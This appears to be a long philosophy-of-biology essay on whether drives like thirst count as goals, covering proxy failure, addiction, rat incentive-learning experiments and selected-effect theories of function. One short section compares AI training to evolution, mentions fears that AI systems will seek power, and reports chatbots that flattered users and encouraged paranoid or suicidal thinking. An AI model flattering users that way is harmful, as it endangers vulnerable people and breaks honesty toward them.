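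Addictive drugs show how a person's drives could stop serving reproductive success. Normally, an unexpected reward sets off a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the brain connections behind whatever led to the reward. John and colleagues treat dopamine as the brain's proxy for value, and the brain's representations of different actions as agents competing for priority. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, whether or not they benefit the body, and so strengthen the connections behind drug-taking. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses, values other activities less, and may neglect food and friends.

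Mayflies are drawn to asphalt because their surroundings changed and an old cue stopped being reliable. John and colleagues' account covers this case too, because a proxy can suit only the limited range of conditions in which it evolved. Although nobody gains from attracting more mayflies to a road, the gap between a drive and reproductive success is likely to keep growing where someone profits from a stronger response. A food company, for example, has a reason to keep looking for foods that are harder to stop eating.

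### What limits the damage

If the regulator is itself under selection, it may evolve in response to the failure. John and colleagues describe an example from pregnancy in primates. Mothers' bodies once used a hormone as a sign of whether an embryo was viable, and embryos evolved to produce a similar hormone. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that healthy embryos produce 12 units and weak ones 6, and that a pregnancy continues only above 10. A mutation that doubles output takes weak embryos to 12, so their pregnancies continue. If mothers that require 20 units then have healthier young, the requirement rises. Healthy embryos with the mutation produce 24 units and still meet it, but weak ones no longer do.

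In this example the proxy is as informative as it was at first, but every embryo has to produce twice as much of the hormone. John and colleagues call repeated rounds of this the "proxy treadmill". It may be why the embryos of humans and other primates now produce so much of the hormone.

Heylighen argued that selection limits the failure of vicarious selectors, and it limits the failure of drives in a similar way. Tomasik expects that if drugs were common enough in an animal's surroundings, selection would eventually favour individuals that found them less rewarding. This protection takes generations to evolve, so it doesn't help individuals harmed in the meantime.

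A proxy is also safer if an animal can't produce it without producing the benefit, or if the reward for it is weaker. Economists have found that an employer with an imperfect measure of performance should tie less pay to it. Drives that fade as the animal meets its needs may have a similar effect, since a rat that stops wanting sugar after a few mouthfuls can do itself only limited harm. People have other defences, such as self-control and laws, and most people resist at least some of their harmful impulses every day.

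John and colleagues admit that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure. Their account is also difficult to use in support of the argument about drives, because whether something counts as a failure depends on which goal we have in mind. Aspartame fails as a source of energy but succeeds as a way to avoid calories. Addiction is a failure whether the goal is fitness or the person's wellbeing. So we can't show that reproductive success is an organism's goal by listing the ways its drives fail to achieve it.

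### Several drives in place of one

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary on John and colleagues' article, that the main protection against proxy failure is having many proxies. The hypothalamus contains separate circuits for needs such as feeding, drinking and mating. Other circuits learn more flexible goals, and the striatum, a region that helps select actions, arbitrates between the goals. Each goal is an imperfect proxy for fitness, but together they track fitness better than any one of them would if the animal pursued it to excess. On this view, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on one goal.

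If an animal wanted only sweetness and found an unlimited supply of something sweet with no food value, it would stay there until it died. An animal with separate drives would get thirstier, then more tired, and eventually thirst or tiredness would make it leave. The mice that switched between food and water after long runs of each show how such an interruption might work.

Having several drives gives an animal only limited protection against false signals. It does little for an adult mayfly, which has only a few hours to mate. It also depends on the drives being separate enough that one false signal can't affect them all, and many drives influence behaviour partly through dopamine. A drug that acts directly on dopamine may therefore override several of them at once. If animals compare their needs on a common scale, as Spurrett suggests, anything that distorts that scale is more dangerous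 than a false signal of sweetness.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues offer examples but do not test their claim. Researchers could test it using simulated creatures like those that evolved their own evaluations. They could give some creatures a single drive and others several, add a worthless source of reward to their world, and see which survived longer.

### Opposite lessons for artificial intelligence

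In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training AI systems to evolution. Selection for reproduction produced people who use contraception, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to likewise produce systems with goals their makers never intended.

Animals compete for resources because selection favoured those that did. Developers and users instead select AI systems for usefulness, so Heylighen thinks these systems have no drive to survive or dominate, and that fears that they will seek power are misplaced. He worries more that they will be too eager to please.

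He cites reports from 2025 and 2026 of chatbots that encouraged users' paranoid or suicidal thinking. In these cases, the developers wanted helpful answers and got flattery, the sort of gap between training and result that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But a chatbot that agrees with everything isn't trying to protect itself or gain power, which fits Heylighen's view.

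## What makes a drive a goal

Whether drives work as goals, as the last step of the argument claims, depends on what a goal is. A mayfly that lays its eggs on a road, for example, isn't guided by the prospect of offspring. It may be seeking water, or it may only be responding to light.

Researchers use "goal-directed" in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, an insect that flies towards a light is goal-directed. In the narrow sense, which Okasha finds among researchers who study animal minds, behaviour is goal-directed only if it comes from something like a belief and a desire. These researchers use the insect as a standard example of an animal without a goal, and a rat working its way through a maze is a likely example of one with a goal. Thirst could therefore be a goal in the broad sense but not in the narrow one.

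### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose without mentioning minds. They called behaviour teleological if negative feedback controls it, which means that the system detects how far it is from some final state and acts to reduce the gap. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its hands aren't heading for any final position.

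"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) gives the example of a person drinking a glass of water. The person decides to bring the glass to their mouth but doesn't choose which muscles to contract, and feedback corrects the movement on the way. In people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. A machine with badly adjusted feedback goes wrong in the same way.

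Drinking is therefore goal-directed on this account, but a snake's strike at a frog doesn't count as teleological because it is too fast for feedback to correct. It is hard to see why a snake that aims and misses should have less of a goal than one that can adjust its aim mid-strike.

Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed a more general version, known as the systems view. On this view, goal-directed systems have two main features:

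- *Plasticity*: the system can reach the same state from different starting points or by different routes.
- *Persistence*: the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that state.

Nagel's example was the regulation that keeps human blood at about 90 percent water. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the kidneys remove water faster when the blood contains too much, and the muscles release more into the blood when it contains too little.

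A thirsty animal's behaviour has both features. The animal can reach water from many places, goes around obstacles and tries another pool if the first is dry. On the systems view, its behaviour is clearly goal-directed, and we can say so without knowing anything about its mind. But many things without goals also have both features.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person's blood is 92 percent water and the body halves the excess every ten minutes. The level falls to 91 percent, then to 90.5. Now suppose someone pushes a marble 2 centimetres from the bottom of a bowl of syrup, and it halves its distance from the bottom every second. It moves to 1 centimetre, then to 0.5. Both follow the same rule:

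next gap = ½ × present gap

The marble rolls to the bottom of the bowl from any side, and it rolls back if someone pushes it away. It is as plastic and persistent as the blood, but few people would say it has a goal.

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring the variables that control a goal-directed system to be independent of one another. Bedau considers several versions of this requirement, along with other possible repairs, and finds a problem with each:

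| Extra requirement | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent influences | Lets in a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature |
| At least two independent restoring forces | Lets in a steel pendulum that both gravity and a magnet pull back |
| Restoring forces that are also coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately |
| Restoring forces independent of the disturbances | Excludes most real regulation, which works by matching its response to the disturbance |
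| A balance that depends on the system's own structure | Lets in the marble, which stops returning if someone smashes the bowl |
| A complicated causal connection | Lets in a pendulum with enough extra machinery |

For the last of these, Bedau imagines a pendulum above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, with a rubber band that warms up according to the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum is very complicated, but it still has no goal.

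### Whether a goal has to be good for something

Bedau concludes that marbles and pendulums lack value. Their return to rest usually benefits nobody, whereas regulating the blood benefits the animal. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using an organ made of a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system because its movement helps the creature.

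Bedau uses "good for" to mean serving the interests of something that can be better or worse off. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant presumably has no feelings about it. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but water isn't good for it because it has no interests.

Thirst passes this test easily, since drinking is usually good for a thirsty animal. Harmful drives are harder to account for. Someone addicted to a drug may plan all day how to get it, and it would be strange to deny that getting the drug is their goal just because it is bad for them. Bedau could reply that the brain systems behind the craving are usually beneficial. Whether someone has a goal today would then depend partly on what happens in other cases.

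In *Function and Teleology*, Garson discusses a similar problem with defining functions by their benefits. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, but hardly any sperm do, so what usually happens can be a poor guide to function. Garson also points out that values are hard to fit into a scientific description of nature. That objection is weaker here, because biologists can find out whether water makes a plant healthier without settling any ethical question. But addiction suggests that a benefit may help explain why an animal has a drive without being what makes something its goal.

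### Missing goals and rival goals

Okasha raises a different problem for the systems view. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up. The salmon seems to have a goal, but there is no stream for it to reach or be guided by. Similarly, a thirsty animal can walk to a pool that has dried up.

A defender of the systems view could say that the thirsty animal's goal is a state of its body, such as the right concentration of salts in its blood. The animal can detect how far it is from that state whether or not the pool is dry. But this doesn't explain why the animal is walking to that pool rather than somewhere else.

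The animal's behaviour also fits several goals at once. When it drinks, it wets its mouth, fills its stomach, dilutes its blood and improves its chances of having offspring. If it reaches water by many routes and despite obstacles, it usually achieves all these results too. Garson thinks critics exaggerate this problem, because anyone who knows some physiology can identify 90 percent water as the goal of blood regulation. The goal of drinking is harder to identify from physiology. Mice stop drinking before their blood has recovered, so the sensation of drinking seems important, but very salty water quiets their thirst neurons for only about a minute.

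Okasha also notes that human behaviour can be goal-directed without being very persistent. People try something once and give up, or change their minds halfway. Someone can want a drink without being bothered to get out of bed for it.

Experimenters can sometimes separate possible goals that normally go together. Larry Wright's plankton, which move up and down in the water over the day, are an example. Harris, in *The role of endogenous rhythms in vertical migration*, describes an experiment that he and Wolfe published in 1955. They kept a population in a tank of water mixed with a little Indian ink and varied the light overhead. The animals went through their whole daily migration in any artificial day of at least two hours. During this "day", the brightness at their average depth stayed constant.

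The goal of the plankton's movement, in the systems sense, is therefore constant light. The plankton kept following it even in a laboratory tank, where this presumably didn't help them avoid predators, the movement's likely function.

The tank experiment shows what the plankton follow, but not whether anything inside them represents a preferred brightness. The same behavior can have different causes in different systems, so several accounts of goals require a particular kind of cause.

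### Programs inside the animal and fields outside it

On Mayr's program view, as Okasha describes it, a goal-directed process has an endpoint and an evolved program inside the organism that guides the process towards it. Feedback makes the process more precise but isn't what makes it goal-directed. Mayr called a program "closed" if its instructions are fixed in the genes and "open" if learning can change them. Thirst would be an open program, since an animal has an inborn tendency to drink but learns where to find water. Thirst can have a goal even when an animal walks to a pool that turns out to be dry, because the program exists before the walk begins.

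Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but has no goal. He also pointed out that we judge whether behaviour is goal-directed without being able to see any program, and Patrick Suppes agreed with him in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*. Okasha replies that this second objection confuses how we recognise goal-directed behaviour with what makes it goal-directed. People could recognise water long before they knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen.

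Okasha himself objects that the genome isn't much like a program. Which genes are active often depends on conditions outside them, so the genome doesn't work like a fixed list of instructions. When an animal becomes thirsty, it has the same genes as it had an hour earlier, but the state of its body has changed, and this starts the search for water. Allowing programs to be open doesn't solve the problem, because Mayr still expected the program to start the process.

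Another weakness of Mayr's definition is that we would need to know what an end is before we could identify a program. Garson quotes him as defining a program as information that controls a process, "leading it toward a given end".

McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, argues that plastic and persistent behaviour nearly always depends on a field, his term for a larger structure that surrounds and directs the organism. A sea turtle uses the earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where it hatched. If a current carries it off course, the magnetic field can still guide it back. A bacterium follows a chemical gradient, and a homing torpedo follows the sound of the ship. The mayflies on the road fit this account well, since the polarised light from the asphalt guides them whether or not there is any water.

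McShea's account covers far more than animals. He thinks most large evolutionary trends, if they happened, would count as goal-directed to some degree, because selection by the surroundings can steer a lineage back after a disturbance. He doesn't mean that anything intends the result. But if a trend in body size can have a goal in this sense, the standard for saying that thirst has one is very low.

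Fields also leave out differences in animals' internal states. Two zebras may stand in the same place and see the same river, but only the thirsty one walks to it. McShea accepts that internal mechanisms are essential, and argues only that the information about where to go has to come from the field. He may be right, but that helps explain how an animal finds water, not why it is looking for it.

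### An inner state that stands for the goal

Okasha thinks the most promising account is that goal-directed behaviour comes partly from an inner state that represents the goal. The state doesn't have to be conscious. A system might, for example, compare a representation of how things should be with how they are and act to reduce the difference.

Requiring that an organism represent its goal would solve several of the earlier problems. An animal can have water as its goal at a pool that has dried up, because it can represent water that isn't there. Someone who wants a drink but stays in bed can also represent having one. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl has no such goal, because nothing in it represents the bottom. And if we knew what the animal represented, we could tell whether its goal was water, a wet mouth or offspring.

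The account is harder to apply to simpler regulation. Some state of the brain may represent the right concentration of the blood, in which case even the control of the kidneys is goal-directed, or the body may react to the concentration without representing anything. To decide, we need to know what a representation is. Garson explains that many philosophers define representations by their functions, because a representation can be wrong much as an organ can malfunction. If functions depend on past selection, then having a goal does too.

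We also can't assume that clever behaviour requires a representation of the goal. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments have found that the spiders follow a simple rule, turning according to whether they can see horizontal lines, although they seem to study the route before they set off. A thirsty animal that takes a clever route to water might also be following a simple rule.

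The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two stricter tests, which Okasha summarises. The animal's action must depend both on whether it currently wants the result and on its knowledge that the action causes the result. Experimenters can check the first by making the reward less valuable (outcome devaluation) and the second by changing which action produces the reward.

### Rats that kept working for a drink

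In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) altered the value of a drink by changing how thirsty rats were. They tested 32 rats, half with a lemon-flavoured carbohydrate solution and half with a slightly bitter sugar solution.

For six days, the rats alternated between 22.5 hours without water and unlimited water. Half tried the drink on days when they were thirsty, and the other half on days when they weren't. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. After the last training session, the researchers kept half of each group thirsty and gave the other half unlimited water. The next day, they gave every rat the lever for 30 minutes.

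Pressing the lever no longer produced anything. This was essential to the test, because a rat that got the drink could have found out during the session how much it liked it now. The rats had to rely on what they already knew. The table gives the average number of presses as a percentage of the number in the last training session:

| When the rats had first tried the drink | Thirsty during the test | Not thirsty during the test |
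|---|---|---|
| When thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| When not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

If thirst directly controlled how hard rats worked for a drink, both groups in the right-hand column should have pressed less than the thirsty rats. Only the rats that had tried the drink when they weren't thirsty pressed less. The others, which had never done so, kept pressing as though the drink were still worth the effort. Their average was higher than that of the thirsty rats, but each average covers only eight animals, so the difference could be due to chance.

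Lopez and colleagues conclude that rats have to learn how valuable a drink is both when they are thirsty and when they aren't. They call this incentive learning. A rat that has drunk the solution only when thirsty has no reason to expect it to be less good at other times. When the lever started to produce the drink again, the rats that weren't thirsty pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty rats did, whether or not they had been thirsty when they first tried it.

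This experiment doesn't show that the rats knew what the lever did. They might have learned only that the drink turned up in that chamber, and differed in how excited they were to be there. So Lopez and colleagues ran another experiment, in which each rat tried one of the two drinks when thirsty and the other when not thirsty. Then, with all the rats thirsty, they trained them to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for the other. Twelve of the 36 rats failed to learn to pull the chain, which left 24.

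By the end of training, the rats did each action about six times a minute. The researchers then gave them unlimited water and tested them without either drink. The rats did less of whichever action had produced the drink they had tried when they weren't thirsty. They had received both drinks in the same chamber and were equally thirsty when they chose between the lever and the chain, so to explain the difference we have to suppose that they knew which action led to which drink.

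These rats pass Dickinson's test for wanting the result, and seem to have the kind of knowledge his other test requires. But their goal is the drink, not the thirst. Thirst affects how valuable the drink is, and in these experiments it did so only through what the rats had learned. A drive is therefore better described as something that can give an animal a goal than as a goal itself.

Hunger works similarly. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and then let them eat their fill. The full rats pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to work for sugar solution or dry pellets, then made them thirsty instead. The thirsty rats worked harder for the solution than for the pellets only if they had already tried both while thirsty.

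Even avoiding heat can depend on this kind of learning. Rats that had learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room went on avoiding it in a cold room, where its warmth should have been welcome. They avoided it less only if they had already experienced the lamp in the cold.

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts these results with those from the rats that suddenly wanted salt. The findings may not conflict, because the salt rats were only approaching a cue, while the thirsty rats were working for an outcome. Evolution could have given rats the tendency to find water good when they are thirsty, and each rat's own experience could have turned particular drinks into goals.

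### The same action as a goal and as a habit

By Dickinson's standard, a well-practised rat that keeps pressing a lever when it is full is acting out of habit, even though a less practised rat makes the same movement to get food. Someone who judged the rats only by their persistence might think the habitual one had the stronger goal.

An animal can work for a result without knowing that the result has become less valuable. The rats that kept pressing when they weren't thirsty also looked as if they were acting out of habit, but they had had the same lever training as the rats that slowed down and differed only in when they had first tried the drink. Before deciding that an action is a habit, an experimenter has to make sure that the animal has had a chance to learn that the result is less valuable.

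Okasha thinks Dickinson's requirement about causal knowledge is too strict. An animal might act on something like a desire and a belief without being able to work out that a particular action causes a particular result. He would call behaviour goal-directed when it is too flexible and complex to explain without beliefs and desires. For example, piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near their young, and adjust the act to the predator's position and movements. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau argues that the bird wants to lead the predator away.

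This standard would probably include more animals, but it is also less certain. *Portia* spiders seemed to need an explanation in terms of planning until someone found the rule they follow. Dickinson's tests may miss some animals that have goals, but passing them is strong evidence of having one. We have that evidence for thirst in rats but not for mayflies, and the tests can't be applied to a bacterium that can only run or tumble.

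### Whether we only imagine goals

People see intentions and purposes in many things from an early age, often where there are none. Okasha suggests that scientists and philosophers may do this too. The processes they have called goal-directed include a tadpole turning into a frog, a salamander regrowing a leg, a salmon returning to its stream and a person writing an article. These work in quite different ways, and understanding one doesn't help us understand the others. Perhaps all they have in common is that they remind us of someone with an aim, in which case we are projecting goals onto nature.

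This would be a serious problem for anyone who wants a single theory to cover tadpoles, kidneys and thirsty rats, but less of one for the claim about the rats. Okasha thinks some animals probably do act on goals. He argues that if representations cause much of what people do, they likely also cause much of what some animals with similar brains and a shared ancestry do.

David McFarland, who studied how thirsty animals peck for water, denied that even people have goals. He thought natural selection has programmed us with the delusion that our actions are goal-directed. Okasha's interpretation is that McFarland didn't believe in mental representations because he couldn't reconcile beliefs and desires with what neuroscientists find in the brain, and that he denied goals for this reason. If McFarland is right, selection has made us believe we have goals when we have none, and the last step of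 the argument fails for every animal.

But the lever and chain experiment is hard to explain unless something in the rat's brain links each action to a particular drink and records how good that drink was. McFarland could accept that such a state exists but refuse to call it a representation. He would then be disagreeing mainly about the word, because the state would still do most of what we expect a goal to do.

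The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we should ask whether it is useful to treat an animal as if it had beliefs and desires, which he calls taking the intentional stance, rather than whether it really has them. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, someone who assumed that rats want a drink only when thirsty would have correctly predicted the behaviour of only some rats. They would have done better by also assuming that a rat can be mistaken about how good a drink will be. We gain nothing by treating a marble in a bowl as if it had beliefs, since the bowl's shape and gravity already explain where the marble goes.

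Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line, since most biological traits come in degrees. Some cases can still be clear, and calling the spider a planner was a mistake that experiments could correct. But if having a goal really differs from behaving in every way as if one had it, no experiment on animals could detect the difference.

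## Whether selection can be the source of a goal

A rat that chooses between a lever and a chain based on which drink is worth having seems to have a goal. Natural selection presumably explains how rats got brains that can do this. But the last step of the argument about drives can be read as the stronger claim that the drink is the rat's goal partly because of what happened to its ancestors. On that reading, an identical rat with a different past might have no goal.

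What something is sometimes depends on how it was made. A footprint has to be made by a foot, so a hollow of the same shape worn in mud by rain isn't a footprint. A dent, however, can have any cause. If goals are like dents, selection only explains why animals have them, but if they are like footprints, selection could be part of what makes them goals.

### Functions as selected effects

Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Garson points out that this is puzzling, because it seems to explain the stripes by one of their own effects. But the effect that explains a zebra's stripes occurred in its ancestors. Their stripes deterred flies, so they left more young, which inherited the stripes. In the same way, an animal gets thirsty today because thirst made its ancestors drink.

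Larry Wright turned this idea into a general definition in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives it in two parts. The function of X is Z if:

1. Z is a result of X being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Wright's definition of function is too loose. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole, and the current that flows through him as a result stops him from letting go. By Wright's definition, the function of his grip is to let electricity through, because that is why he is still gripping the pole. Wright accepted this and later added that the result must be beneficial.

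Other philosophers instead specified what kind of history gives something a function. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defends the view that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a broader version. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing something if it is a copy of earlier things that did it, and exists partly because they did. This covers words, tools and customs as well as hearts.

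Millikan's main argument for looking to the past is that things can have functions they can't perform. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function. Robert Cummins instead defines a part's function by what it contributes to the abilities of a larger system. By his definition, a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping. His definition also gives clouds the function of making rain, because they supply it in the water cycle. Millikan finds this definition useful for explaining how systems work, but says it leaves out purpose, since it gives a function to clouds, which have no purpose.

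The history of thirst therefore gives a standard of success and failure that doesn't require foresight. Thirst succeeds when it has the effect that helped thirst spread in the past. If an animal's thirst neurons stop working and it never drinks, its thirst has malfunctioned. Thirst can also fail without malfunctioning, as when the neurons work normally but every pool is dry.

Some traits are beneficial only while they are rare, and some change the surroundings that made them beneficial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Joshua Christie and colleagues that such cases are common, so a single selected effect often can't explain why a trait exists. Okasha replied that the problem may be less serious if evolution usually settles into a stable state. Thirst is one of the easier cases, because an animal that is short of water benefits from drinking however many others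 do the same.

### From functions to goals

A heart has a function but no goal, so the theory needs another step to explain goals. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* outlines one strategy, which is to explain representations by the functions of biological systems and those functions by evolution. If having a goal means representing it, selection would then determine an animal's goals.

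The strategy allows for mistakes. Someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street might see it as a cat. If the resulting brain state represents what it has the function of responding to, it can represent a cat even though paper caused it. If it represented whatever caused it, it would represent paper, and there would be no mistake. Millikan argues that conscious purposes also have functions, and that these functions match what the person has in mind.

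In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru (2024) defines a function using something like a goal instead of natural selection, partly because requiring selection excludes too much. In an example from Philip Kitcher, a moth's wing pattern evolved long ago as camouflage. More recently, a few moths with better patterns appeared, but insecticide happened to kill them. The old pattern has survived by luck, not by recent selection, but its function still seems to be hiding the moth.

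If we drop the requirement for selection, though, we need another way to exclude cases like the man's grip on the pole. Capraru requires that the effect help whatever produced the trait to reach a "homestate", his name for what the systems view calls a goal. An antelope's homestates include being safe and being full. On his account, thirst has the function of making an animal drink because drinking helped its ancestors reach their homestates, and this partly explains why the animal and its thirst exist.

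The proposal works well for the moths, because camouflage helped their ancestors survive whether or not any rivals had worse camouflage. But Capraru avoids calling homestates goals because he doesn't think tending towards one is enough for having a purpose. If he is right, his clause doesn't explain where purposes come from. If, however, tending towards a homestate is enough, animals had goals before their traits had functions, so the functions can't be the source of the goals.

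Capraru also thinks some organisms, perhaps retroviruses, may be too simple to have enough homestates of their own. He suggests that evolution itself could supply the homestate for these organisms. Plants in dry places tend to evolve leaves that lose less water, and if someone kept removing the best-adapted plants, the change would slow but eventually recover. He denies that this gives evolution a purpose. But if becoming better adapted counts as a homestate, almost anything selection favours will satisfy his new clause, and for these organisms his theory will differ little from the one he set out to improve.

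### What thirst was selected for

If selection determines an animal's goals, it has to favour one description of them over the others. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. In its natural surroundings most of these are flies, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Catching the pellet is a mistake if the frog's goal is to catch flies, or food, but a success if its goal is to catch small dark things.

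The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that evolution can't determine whether a frog's goal is to catch flies or to catch small dark things. If every small dark thing in the ancestral pond was a fly, snapping at either would have fed the same frogs, so the history is the same whichever one we say selection favoured. An engineer who built a fly-catching machine could tell us which description she had in mind, but natural selection has no intentions that could decide between them. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* dates the objection to 1990 and cites more than a dozen attempts to answer it.

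One answer uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* something and selection *for* a property. If a sieve lets only the smallest balls through, and all the smallest balls are green, the sieve selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. It would let through a small red ball but not a large green one.

If the dark things that frogs caught had been pellets, catching them would not have fed the frogs. If the flies had been pale and the frogs had still caught them, the frogs would have eaten just as well. Catching food therefore helped the frogs survive, and the food's darkness did not. This is a good reply to Fodor, because no mind is needed for one property to cause an advantage while another merely accompanies it.

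However, the reply doesn't settle which link in a causal chain is the goal. Thirst makes an animal look for water, and drinking the water dilutes its blood, which keeps it alive and so lets it have young. None of these effects merely accompanies the others, so selection favoured thirst for finding water, for correcting the concentration of the blood and for leaving offspring. Okasha thinks that picking out one effect in such a chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention, and that the same is probably true of "the" goal.

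Some choices of function are still more useful than others. Hearts, kidneys and thirst all contribute to producing offspring, so naming offspring as the function doesn't distinguish them. If an animal drinks normally but is infertile, a vet has no reason to suspect a problem with its thirst. Thirst in particular gets the animal to drink, so it makes sense to call that its function. This is a reason for biologists to describe thirst that way, but it doesn't tell us what the animal's goal is.

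Fred Dretske, who thought a state represents what it has the function of indicating, ran into a similar problem with certain ocean bacteria. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so lead them down into mud, away from oxygen that would harm them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths in oxygen-rich water. The bacteria have then made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate mud without oxygen, but the magnets have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

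Dretske once proposed that an animal can represent something only if it can learn new signs of it. The bacteria have only one sign of safe mud. A rat can learn that water follows a light, a sound or the sight of a lever, and it can keep learning new signs. Its expectation of water stays the same when the signs change, so its brain isn't representing any one of them. Dretske later dropped learning as a general requirement, since it would exclude what animals represent through their inborn senses. The proposal still helps explain what thirsty rats represent, because they do learn new signs of water.

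Even this doesn't separate water from the sensation of drinking, which a mouse can get by licking cold metal. To do that, experimenters have to change one and leave the other alone, as they did when they delivered water directly to the stomach. Evolutionary history narrows the possible goals. It gives us no reason to think, for example, that the goal of thirst is to get the feet wet. But if several candidates remain and only how the animal works now can distinguish them, selection alone can't make one of them the goal.

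### An animal without a history

Millikan describes a difficult case for her own theory. Suppose randomly drifting molecules happened to form an exact double of you. Its heart would pump and it would scratch when it itched. But on her theory, neither its heart nor its scratching would have a function, because nothing in it would have been copied from anything. In Donald Davidson's version, the double forms in a swamp, and philosophers call it Swampman.

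If the same accident produced a double of one of the rats trained with the lever and the chain, the double would look for water when it was thirsty. It would have the same connections in its brain as the original, so it would prefer the same drink and use the same action to get it. It would pass every test that the original passed. But if goals depend on selection, only the original has a goal.

Millikan wants to identify what the things we call functional have in common, as chemists did when they found that water is H₂O, rather than describe how people use the word "function". She accepts that many people would say the double's heart has a purpose, but thinks they would be like people who mistake fool's gold for gold. In her view, complex, well-organised behaviour is a reliable sign of purpose but not what purpose consists of, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of an acid but not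 what makes something an acid. She adds that nothing nearly as complex as the double has ever existed without the right sort of history.

Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, offers a more realistic case. Biologists are trying to build living cells from non-living molecules. In 2016, a team led by Steen Rasmussen reported making chemical systems that had a simple metabolism and a container that could grow and divide, but that could not yet copy their own DNA. Nguyen imagines the first complete cell of this kind and calls it Eve. One part of Eve takes in materials and uses them for growth and repair, and Eve would die without it. Taking in and using these materials seems to be the part's function, even though Eve has no ancestors.

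To answer the objection that the part has a function only because Eve's makers intended it to do this job, as watchmakers intend a watch to tell the time, Nguyen imagines a biologist called Alice who has built hundreds of living cells. After a blow to the head, Alice confuses the part that runs the metabolism with the part that stores information. She still remembers how to put a cell together and builds an exact copy of Eve, called Steve. She doesn't intend the part that runs Steve's metabolism to do that job, but Nguyen thinks it is still the part's biological function.

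These examples are a serious problem for the view that every function comes from natural selection, but less of a problem for Millikan's broader version. Alice assembles the parts that way because cells built like that have lived, so Steve's parts are copies of earlier parts that worked. Eve's parts could get their functions from their makers' purposes, and only an accidental double has neither kind of history.

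There is also a more ordinary reason to doubt that goals depend on history in the way functions do. Most philosophers who explain functions by selection accept that a trait can lose its function. Ostrich wings, for example, no longer have the function of flight, though the wings of the ostrich's ancestors did. Suppose that a liking for sweetness stopped contributing to survival or reproduction and, many generations later, had lost its function. Someone born then could have the same liking, in the same kind of brain, as someone born today, and could cross town for the same cake. It would be odd to say that only the person born today had the cake as a goal.

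Defenders of the theory could reply that the later person's goal comes from learning. Several of them, including Garson, extend selection to processes within one lifetime, such as the brain keeping some connections and losing others. The accidental rat could then soon acquire functions. If it learned to press a new lever for water, the habit would exist because pressing had brought water before. But the rat would have learned the habit only because it already found water worth having, and on this theory the part of its brain that made it value water would still have no function.

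Millikan could reasonably insist that the double has no functions, because "function" is a theoretical term and she can choose a definition for its usefulness. The claim that the double isn't after the drink is harder to defend, because a researcher who wanted to predict or explain what it did next would need the same account of its preferences and knowledge as for the original. In a related argument, van Hateren says that if an organ's function consists only of its history, having the function adds nothing to what the organ's physical parts already do. He therefore looks for goals in a process at work in the organism now.

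### Whether survival came first

Some philosophers of biology hold that a part has a function if it helps to keep the whole organism going and the organism in turn keeps the part going. These views are called self-maintenance or organisational accounts. The heart pumps blood around the body, and some of that blood supplies the heart's own muscle with oxygen. Thirst fits this pattern well, because the brain cells that make an animal drink would soon die if it didn't. An accidental double of the animal would have all the same functions, because on these accounts they depend on what its parts do now.

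Heylighen and Tomas Veloz led a project called *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)* at the Free University of Brussels' Center Leo Apostel from 2020 to 2023. Its researchers argue that evolutionary theory explains how living things get better at surviving but not how survival became a goal. They look for the answer in networks of chemical reactions they call organisations, which produce only substances already in the network and replace the ones they use up.

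A simple made-up network has two reactions and a steady supply of some raw material:

A + raw material → B + B

B + raw material → A

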